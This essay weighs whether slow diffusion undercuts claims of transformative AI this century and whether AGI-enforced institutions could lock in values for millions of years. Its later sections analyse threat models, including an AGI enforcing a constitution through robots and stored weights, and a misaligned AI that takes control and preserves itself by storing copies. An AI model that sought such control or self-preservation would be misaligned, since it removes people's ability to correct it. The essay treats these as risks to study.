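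To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, no serious harm to any patient, and the state's written approval. The company says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, which would put it just above the target. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different review intervals, and an end date of October 5, 2027.

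The arrangement is a temporary exemption from some of Utah's rules. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state doesn't endorse the product, and the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in *ASCO AI in Oncology* whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether only licensed humans may prescribe.

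An AI could therefore go from having two doctors check every prescription to a spot check of one in ten within about 12 weeks, which is very quick for medicine, though this would cover only one mild condition in one state. Utah had already let a different company's AI renew existing prescriptions, and early data from the state showed that reviewers in that pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The state still removed one drug from the list and added outside checks of the company's figures. This kind of caution might cause a delay of a year or two if regulators approve many such pilots at once, but the delay could be decades if they insist on finishing each pilot before starting the next.

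### How to tell fast diffusion from slow

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted electricity, and firms probably have too. Parts of the software industry have already reorganised extensively. Elsewhere, the figures show fairly shallow use, small average time savings and, at most, fewer openings for beginners. Because useful agents are so recent, we would expect to see such figures in the early years of either a slow or a fast diffusion, so we can't yet use them to tell which is happening. The argument that AI is a "normal technology" relies on the historical part of this evidence.

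The next few years should be more informative. If adoption continues at its present pace and the share of adopters using AI in four or more functions stays the same, a little under 20% of American firms would be using it that widely by 2030. This is a rough baseline for the first row below.

| What to watch | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using AI in four or more functions | half or more by 2030 | a fifth or less by 2030 |
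| Productivity growth | rises in nearly every industry, as in the 1920s | rises mainly in software and a few kinds of office work |
| Competition | new firms built around AI quickly take customers from established ones | established firms add AI to existing jobs and keep their customers |
| Medical rules | other states copy Utah, and AI prescribes for many conditions | each drug and condition needs its own pilot |

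All of these figures could also stay low because AI can't yet do the work, rather than because it spreads slowly. The fairest test is to pick a task that AI already does reliably and cheaply, such as renewing a routine prescription, and measure how long it takes for most patients to get it done that way. If it takes two or three years across many such tasks, electric motors are a poor guide to how fast AI spreads. If it takes fifteen years, radical change could still come this century, but hardly soon after the technology that made it possible.

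## Does slow diffusion defeat the claim?

The best-known argument against sudden change from AI is based on how slowly past technologies spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make it in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it. They count those two technologies as normal as well, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

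Their argument for gradual change has three premises:

1. AI affects society when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. People, organisations and laws adapt slowly, and better AI doesn't make them adapt much faster.
3. Where mistakes are costly, caution slows adoption further.

They conclude that transformation will take decades, even if AI's capabilities improve very quickly. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities.

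They also hold a stronger premise, that AI can become good at many important tasks only by learning from real use. The three numbered premises put a delay between transformative AI and its effects, but if this one is also true, transformative AI itself will come later, and perhaps so gradually that there is no clear date from which to measure "soon after".

### Does AI have to spread widely to matter?

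The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research soon produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt AI. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Their research could set off an intelligence explosion, and slow adoption by hospitals and insurers wouldn't prevent it. Governments and armed forces had also started adopting AI by mid-2025. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

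*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) answers that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. However capable a model becomes, somebody still has to give it access to patients, money or factories. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

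*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI because the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this omission a serious gap. Armed forces buy AI from the same companies as everyone else, so a government that fears losing an arms race may be unwilling to restrain those companies.

The premise is convincing for most of AI's benefits, since a new drug helps nobody until doctors prescribe it. It is much less convincing for power, because one army or one company could change everyone's future while most offices carry on as before. The few industries Karnofsky considers sufficient are an intermediate case, because chips, energy and robots don't need the rest of the economy to reorganise, but they need sites, permits and builders.

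### Can organisations adapt faster this time?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people blame slow diffusion for what is really a lack of ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. A company also risks choosing badly when it hires a person, but it could run another copy of an AI that had already proved itself.

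This is a good reply to the comparison with electric motors. Factories had to change their buildings to suit the motor, but an AI that could do a whole job would adapt to the firm, as a new employee does. Today's adoption figures are also weak evidence of how fast such an AI would spread, because they cover AI that can do only parts of most jobs.

But the analogy has limits. Foreign doctors and lawyers usually have to requalify before they can practise, however skilled they are. Immigrants also arrive in modest numbers and mostly take jobs that already exist. If a company with 100 employees suddenly had 10,000 capable AI workers, it would have to find useful work for them, decide who was responsible for their mistakes, and deal with suppliers that still worked at the old speed.

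AI might help with some of this. The AI Futures Project expects very advanced AI to help companies retrofit factories and persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Steve Newman suggests that AI might be flexible enough to adapt to a job, where earlier technologies required people to redesign the job.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI often speeds up steps that aren't causing the delay. Earlier technologies have already made much of the easy work efficient, and the remaining work is slow because of regulation or because many parties have to agree. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

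Both sides are probably right about part of the delay. Suppose a group of hospitals needs ten years to reorganise around a new diagnostic tool. Seven years are spent on work such as testing the tool on old records, rewriting software and training staff, and three are spent waiting for committees and regulators. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the total falls to 3.7 years, but waiting then accounts for about four fifths of it, so further improvements in AI will hardly help.

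### Cowen's half a percentage point

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about what AI models will be able to do, so his case for slow change relies almost entirely on how people will use them. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point.

One of Cowen's reasons is that much of the economy is government-run, subsidised or inefficient for other reasons, and will be slow to use AI well. He gives university faculty senates as an example. Baumol's cost disease tends to increase these sectors' share of the economy.

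He also expects people to limit what AI can achieve. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of the US drug regulator would limit how many reached patients. Similarly, once AI is the strongest member of a team, making it cleverer will help little while the team still includes people.

That argument is weaker if AI can do the whole job. A company slowed down by its human staff would then have a strong reason to take them out of the process, and a rival with no human staff would have an advantage. Cowen allows an exception for machines that don't need to work with people, but he thinks it covers only some specialised calculations. With PASTA, the exception might cover a large part of research.

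Cowen's other main reason is the long record of smooth growth. North America has changed enormously since 1600, yet growth has rarely been far from 2% a year for long. Cowen says he can't fully explain this, and warns that anyone else who can't shouldn't confidently predict something very different. The warning is sensible, but the record comes from economies that couldn't manufacture more workers, so it can't settle the dispute over whether AI would remove that constraint.

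An extra half a percentage point would raise annual growth from about 2% to 2.5% and shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28. After 30 years, output would be about 16% higher than on the old path. Cowen says compounding would make the world very different within a few decades. That increase in output would be worthwhile, but far smaller than the increase from an industrial revolution.

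### Are people careful when it matters?

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, and none used modern AI. They attribute much of this delay to safety concerns, because it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave in every situation. They also cite Epic's sepsis tool, which did well in the company's own tests but badly in hospitals.

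Hundreds of hospitals installed the sepsis tool anyway, so although it shows why hospitals should be cautious, it is weak evidence that they are.

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption. In July 2025 the social network X updated its AI, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people soon went back to asking it factual questions. Professionals have also adopted chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

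Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such figures combine risky uses with routine ones. The American Medical Association also found that most doctors use AI, but its count includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This use is also fairly safe, because even an unreliable AI can help a doctor notice a mistake. Malpractice law and professional rules discourage doctors from letting AI make the decision.

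Similarly, people with access to a product don't always use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

The 76% and the 12% can't both be good measures of how many doctors rely on AI for diagnosis, and neither is much evidence about agents, which were hardly in use when the surveys took place. So far, many individuals seem to use AI carelessly, but large institutions rarely seem to delegate whole decisions to it without care. Only careless delegation on a large scale would contradict the premise about caution.

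Competition might make institutions less careful. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Waymo, which they regard as the most careful of the main companies, became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Uber had a lax safety culture and eventually sold its self-driving unit.

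They admit that competition did not reward safety in social media. When a car crashes, everyone can see who made it, but it is much harder to show that a news feed has harmed someone, so companies that neglect safety suffer less for it. Whether competition rewards caution with AI will therefore depend on how visible the harm is. A wrong prescription from an AI doctor would be easy to see, like a car crash, but many small errors in hiring or lending decisions would be harder to detect.

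### Does AI have to learn from real use?

AlphaZero, an AI system from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but they needed over two decades. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that cars took longer because a company has to check that each version is safe before it puts more of them on the road, whereas a bad move in chess harms no one.

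Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important tasks to resemble driving. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, and privacy rules restrict what it can share, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. To learn something new about medicine or economic policy, it would often have to run experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone scale up quickly.

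The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If people can learn from so little experience, a better AI might too. A reader who teaches motorcycle riding doubted this, because learners steer correctly without being able to say how, and even without having seen examples. This suggests that they start with evolved abilities, which AI might have to acquire some other way.

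Patel accepts much of the premise. He describes a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her job involves many such small tasks, so training a model for each one wouldn't be worthwhile. Patel thinks AI needs to learn on the job as people do, and that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

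But he doesn't think this learning has to be slow once AI can do it. Copies of one model could work in thousands of firms and return what they learned to a shared model, whereas a human apprentice's experience mostly stays with the apprentice. If a thousand copies could pool their experience, they would gather more than 80 years of it in a month. There would be diminishing returns, as Patel notes, and privacy rules would keep some lessons inside each firm. Still, the need for real experience implies decades of learning only if each round of experience has to be small, as it was for self-driving cars.

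The AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026 can't decide this, because mathematics is more like chess than like driving: a failed attempt harms nobody.

### The view in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the clearest recent statement of the slow-diffusion view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

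Kapoor and his co-authors place their position between two others. Many heads of AI companies, and some of those companies' strongest critics, believe that superintelligence will overcome all obstacles. Defenders of the status quo believe that technology should fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor's group thinks the defenders are good at finding bottlenecks but wrong to treat them as permanent. If clinical trials delay new drugs, the next step is to ask how to make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

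Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their attitude to automated AI research. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, and they wrote little about it because they didn't think it would overcome the outside limits. Now they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers leading agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check success and tasks where it can't, which would explain why AI can prove famous theorems but still writes poor research papers.

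The restatement makes the forecast more conditional. If people can reform the bottlenecks, the length of the delay is partly a choice. The more the new organisation speeds up drug trials and updates regulation, the less reason there will be to expect a delay of decades.

### Delay or prevention?

Suppose transformative AI, defined by what it can do, arrives in 2035. This table shows when its effects would be complete under three lags, and how late it could arrive and still transform the world by 2100.

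| Lag | Change complete | Soon after transformative AI? | This century? | Latest arrival for change by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2040 | yes | yes | 2095 |
| 15 years | 2050 | debatable | yes | 2085 |
| 40 years | 2075 | no | yes | 2060 |

If transformative AI spread as slowly as electric motors did, the "soon after" part of the claim would therefore be false, but the change would still come 25 years before the end of the century. The "this century" part would be false only if transformative AI arrived after 2060.

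Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, a 5-year lag would lower the probability that the change is complete this century from 67% to about 65%, a 15-year lag to about 60%, and a 40-year lag to about 50%. Even these reductions may be too large, because he defines transformative AI by its effects, so his dates may already include some of the lag.

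Slow diffusion would prevent the change only if it stalled, which sometimes happens. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that public backlash severely limited nuclear power in many countries. But AI has many more uses than nuclear power, and resistance would have to succeed in most of them, in nearly every important country, for the rest of the century.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, or until about 2075. They say they don't know what will come after the world they describe, and they compare trying to foresee it to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as industry automated most physical ones. That would meet the usual definition of transformative AI, even if it happened slowly.

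Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky more directly about who will be in control. In the modest sense of Karnofsky's "most important century," humans stop being the main force in events. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. They argue that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This claim doesn't follow from slow diffusion, and they say that a reader can accept their economic argument without their argument about safety. Humans could also hand over control gradually during a 40-year transition. Anyone who denies that the handover will happen therefore needs the argument about control, because slow diffusion would only delay it.

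### What to do with the extra time

The speed of the change affects what people should do even if the final result is the same. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that many people now expect AGI soon but disagree enormously about how quickly it would change the physical world. She suggests imagining that AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, then asking how many years of progress at the old pace they would make each year. If the answer is 100, a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain a 50-year lead in weapons, compared with a one-year lead if the answer is two.

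She also warns that "slow take-off" has two meanings. Among people who worry about AI, it can mean that the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of automated science, rather than within months. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the change takes decades.

Their policy advice follows from expecting AI to take decades to spread. If harm comes from the way people use AI, and use spreads gradually, governments will have many chances to notice problems and correct them. They need resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage, but they don't need to predict every danger or decide in advance who may have powerful AI. Resilience requires technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences where attackers would strike. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

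They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it would make society depend on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone.

Most of the advice is useful whether the transition is slow or fast, but some of it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making powerful models widely available would help in a slow transition but could make a superintelligence harder to control in a fast one. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable if signs of a fast transition appear early enough to act on, which is much less certain if AI research accelerates inside a few companies.

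Another difficulty is that the institutions that are slow to adopt AI are mostly the same ones that would have to build the defences. A hospital that takes seven years to replace a bad sepsis tool may be just as slow to protect itself against AI-enabled hackers. *AI as Normal Technology* recognises that regulation tends to lag behind technology even when adoption is gradual. A long delay therefore helps institutions prepare only if they adapt faster than the threats develop.

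The AI Futures Project adds that a long delay wouldn't justify waiting. People today wish earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly and built more houses. If the crisis is 50 years away, today's children will face it, and some basic precautions are still worth taking.

### Which observation would divide the two sides?

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and failed to find one. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought them together.

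They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human intentions, that AI should not yet control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They all want independent audits and more openness from AI companies.

Their short-term forecasts overlap too. They thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proofs of 2026 are already some evidence against that forecast, although in most sciences a computer can't check a result the way it can check a proof.

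Their main disagreement is about "strong AGI", which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until it nears that point. Before then, people whose tasks AI takes over can move to tasks it can't do, and those tasks slow change. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks.

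Both sides also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI by about 2035, the normal-technology view will have failed. This is useful because the view can otherwise be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe its core as almost a tautology, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it.

But an answer in 2035 may come too late to be useful. The joint statement calls for measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier, and the disagreement between the two sides suggests one. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it needs feedback from the world. *AI 2027* predicts that the decisive progress will happen inside AI companies.

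So a good test is to give a new model a job that nobody specially trained it for, such as managing a warehouse or handling insurance disputes, and compare it with a capable new employee over several months. The comparison should include its worst mistakes as well as its average performance, since both sides agree that AI can do a task well on average and still sometimes fail far worse than a person would. If new models passed in one occupation after another, capability would not depend on years of real use in each, and AI would look much more like Byrnes's skilled immigrant than like the electric motor. The forecast of decades would look far stronger if each occupation needed its own years of trials, as driving did.

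## Could changes made this century last for millions of years?

Rapid changes don't always last. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Many other rulers and religious or ideological movements have tried to determine the future, and later generations have undone most of their work. Robin Hanson observes in *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias, that descendants have consistently changed their values even when their ancestors disapproved.

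This history supports the "wash out" objection, which holds that the effects of almost any action eventually fade. People who raise it often make an exception for human extinction. If the objection is right, Karnofsky's more ambitious claim fails, because it requires civilisations founded this century to keep their values for billions of years. MacAskill tries to answer the objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

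### Why has nothing lasted so far?

Karnofsky asks what stopped past emperors and governments from keeping their societies as they were. He names six causes of change and thinks technology could weaken five of them much more easily than the sixth.

| Cause of change | How technology might remove it |
| --- | --- |
| Rulers die | digital people need not age, and medicine might stop ageing in everyone else |
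| New generations replace old ones | a population that doesn't die soon fills its territory and has little room for newcomers |
| Chaos: governments can't watch or control everything | whoever runs a virtual world could monitor all of it, and rulers could copy themselves as enforcers |
| Natural events, such as droughts | people could predict and manage them, and digital people need few resources |
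| Governments look for improvements | fewer improvements remain once science nears its limits |
| Other societies compete and attack | unclear, since digital societies could attack each other too |

If these are the main causes, the historical record is weak evidence against lock-in, because we can infer little about rulers who don't have to die from the failure of those who did. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end in stability, but it can't show that our own history is nearing that point. The argument for lock-in depends more on Karnofsky's list of causes, which may be incomplete.

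### What counts as lock-in?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if an informed observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a serious chance. In "global value lock-in", the feature is the values of powerful actors. Only a few of the many sets of values that could have won before the event can still win after it, and powerful actors are unlikely to adopt any of the others.

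Under this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after somebody builds superintelligence. In either case, the government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but the range of likely futures might still depend on which country won.

The definition has no sharp boundary, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty has to disappear. Forethought therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that meet three conditions:

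- They could easily not have happened.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- They predictably change the expected value of the future.

Most of the essay is about the second condition, but the third may be the hardest to meet. If leaders stop dying, for example, they might preserve their prejudices forever, or they might have thousands of years to learn from their mistakes. The effect would last either way, but someone who couldn't tell which outcome was more likely would have no reason to cause or prevent the change.

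### An AI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also explain how a set of rules could last indefinitely. In MacAskill's summary of their argument, a dominant power (a country, a company, an alliance or a world government) wants to make a constitution permanent. It does four things:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do this. The AGI might govern directly. Alternatively, all military and police robots might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and take disputes to the AGI.
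3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AGI behaves, in many places.
4. As later AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court's interpretation.

A single country could do the same at home without ruling the world, and the arrangement would last if the country could hold off its rivals. Two countries could also set up an AGI to enforce a treaty between them. Each would need to verify that the other's robots obeyed the treaty, which would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights.

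The most important assumption is that people can reliably align an AI with a complicated document, which nobody can do yet. If the AGI misunderstood the constitution slightly, the copies would preserve the misunderstanding. The fourth step also requires the original AGI to judge successors that know far more than it does, in a world its makers never imagined. For instance, it might have to decide what counts as a fair election among minds that can copy themselves.

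However, lock-in could still happen if people failed to align AI. A misaligned AI that took control could store copies of itself and check its successors in the same way. The failure could then determine the long-run future, even though people hadn't chosen that future.

### Can a computer file survive for a billion years?

The third step relies on digital error correction, which means storing extra copies of data and using them to repair any that change. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, which is a plausible rate, and the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. With five copies, an error becomes permanent only if at least three of them flip on the same day.

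For a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes), the results after a billion years would be:

| Copies of each bit | Flips on one day that cause a lasting error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 2 | about 2 million errors |
| 5 | 3 | 99.99% chance of no errors |

A fire or earthquake could destroy every copy at one site, so the copies should be spread across several. If there are five sites, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed on any day, and workers replace a lost site within a day, the chance of losing all five at once is about 0.04% over the same billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a lot for all of a civilisation's data, but little for a constitution and the minds of a few rulers.

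These calculations assume that failures are independent, so they don't cover a war, sabotage or a software fault that affects every site. They also assume that somebody keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. Error correction can keep a constitution readable, but enforcing it depends on the AGI and its robots.

Karnofsky imagines using the same technique on a whole society of digital people. The operators of a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever some key feature changed, such as who was in power. He finds this frightening, though he thinks locking in a few things, such as protections for human rights, could be good.

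### More control and fewer disruptions

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the series that contains the essay, adds several mechanisms that don't need a constitution. Some would give today's leaders more control over later ones. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of the regime would not need surveillance. Even without a dictator, designing people's views could end a source of moral progress, if progress depends partly on young people rejecting their elders' views.

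People might also alter their own minds. Someone could choose to be certain of their religion forever, or to obey a teacher and always want to go on obeying.

Other conditions would reduce disruption. Once people had invented nearly everything worth inventing, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A world government would have no foreign rivals. And if defence were much easier than attack, even weak states could hold their territory indefinitely.

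MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that defence will be easier than attack between star systems. An attacker would have to cross many light-years, probably in full view, and its targets might have moved long before it arrived. The defender could also surround its system with dust, which is destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light. The first groups to claim stars might therefore keep them. Sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. MacAskill accepts that fixed borders alone wouldn't amount to lock-in, since ideas could still cross them.

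The economist Bryan Caplan reached a similar conclusion without assuming any of this technology. Writing on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. A regime with free neighbours can't fully solve it, because it has to expose future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. He therefore saw danger in technology that helps with succession and in movement towards world government. The first corresponds to MacAskill's mechanisms for control and the second to the mechanisms that reduce disruption, though in Caplan's account the two depend on each other.

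### From ten years to forever

A government wouldn't need all of these technologies at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone can build a permanent regime.

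Whether it works depends on how quickly the leaders' risk of losing power falls. In every case in this table, they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first 10 years.

| Later risk | Still in power after 10,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% in every further 10 years | effectively zero | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 10% in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last | 35% | 17% | 6% |
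| The same periods, but the risk also halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The middle row is close to the dividing line. If a regime's yearly risk roughly halves each time its years in power double, it lasts a very long time but eventually ends. It can last forever only if the risk falls faster than that. MacAskill states this condition in a footnote but offers no evidence that a real government could meet it. Some of the threats in Karnofsky's list might fade, but a quarrel among the leaders might be as likely in the thousandth year as in the tenth.

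But a regime need not last forever to matter for millions of years. The case in the second row would be enough, and it doesn't require the risk in each period to fall.

MacAskill's own example is hopeful. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States leads the world into the age of superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future without knowing anything about AI.

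### How much would this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. If this century's events shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction, the variance falls by about a third, to 1,660.

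This is a much more modest claim than Karnofsky's about stable galactic civilisations. In the example, the worse side of the bet still wins about one time in five. MacAskill gives the figure as his own view and doesn't derive it from estimates of the separate mechanisms. He also assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would cause explosive technological progress, so doubts about these earlier steps in the argument lower the figure too.

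A fall in variance also doesn't show that anyone can influence the result. A coin toss settles a bet, but nobody can control how the coin lands. MacAskill's third condition requires people to know which actions make the better outcome more likely. For dictatorship, he reasonably argues that the people most likely to seize total power are unusually likely to be cruel, and that a dictator never has to defend their moral views against criticism. His case is weaker for immortality and for changes people make to their own minds, which might have good or bad effects.

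### Is extinction a special case?

Someone who accepts the wash-out objection might decide to work only on preventing extinction. MacAskill thinks this would miss most of the potential gains. Suppose there is an 80% chance that we survive this century, and that if we do, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. The second gain is 36 times as large, but it depends on the improvements lasting.

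He also argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation, since Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Treating both chances as 50% leaves a 25% chance that it stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

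The value of preventing extinction therefore depends on how human civilisation would compare with whatever would replace it, as well as on whether any civilisation is better than none. AI takeover raises the same issue, because an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks the AI's civilisation would be worse in the long run is comparing two civilisations. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but refuse to compare, say, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

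A critic could reply that human-led futures resemble each other much more than they resemble an AI-led one, so comparing a human-led future with an AI-led one is easier than comparing two human-led futures. MacAskill acknowledges this but expects human-led futures to vary dramatically in value. The critic could also accept that the two comparisons are alike and conclude that nobody can make either. So the argument shows that trusting these judgments only about extinction and takeover is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that we should trust them in other cases.

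### Would competition decide instead?

Hanson's main objection to the lock-in argument is that it leaves out competition from rivals. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he considers Karnofsky's virtual worlds that reset themselves. Hanson expects digital people to do almost all the work in their economy, including building the computers they run on. If a government erased its workers and restored copies from generations earlier, the copies would know only how to do outdated jobs. Spies and restrictions on news would also be costly, so freer societies would outcompete such a government. He makes exceptions for a world government and for places where defence is far cheaper than attack, which he says do worry him.

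In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Karnofsky replied that some things can be locked in without much competitive disadvantage, since modern governments have differed greatly in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining economic and military rivals. He also thought several moderate factors could combine. If defence were fairly easy, there were only a few major powers, and they shared some norms, they might prefer to settle empty space rather than fight each other. Hanson then asked for a reason to think either of his exceptions was likely, and said virtual worlds seemed irrelevant to that question. Karnofsky answered that under such conditions virtual worlds would make him much more worried about lock-in. He added that a reset could restore people's minds but keep the results of their research, so less progress would be lost.

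How small a lock-in's economic cost must be depends on whether economies are still growing. If enforcing a creed lowers a society's growth rate by 0.1 percentage points a year, its economy will be about 37% as large as an otherwise identical rival's after 1,000 years, and about one 22,000th as large after 10,000. But once growth has stopped for everyone, a creed that costs 0.1% of output leaves the society's economy only 0.1% smaller. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest during the transition and Karnofsky's near technological maturity, but a creed would have to survive the transition to benefit from the end of growth.

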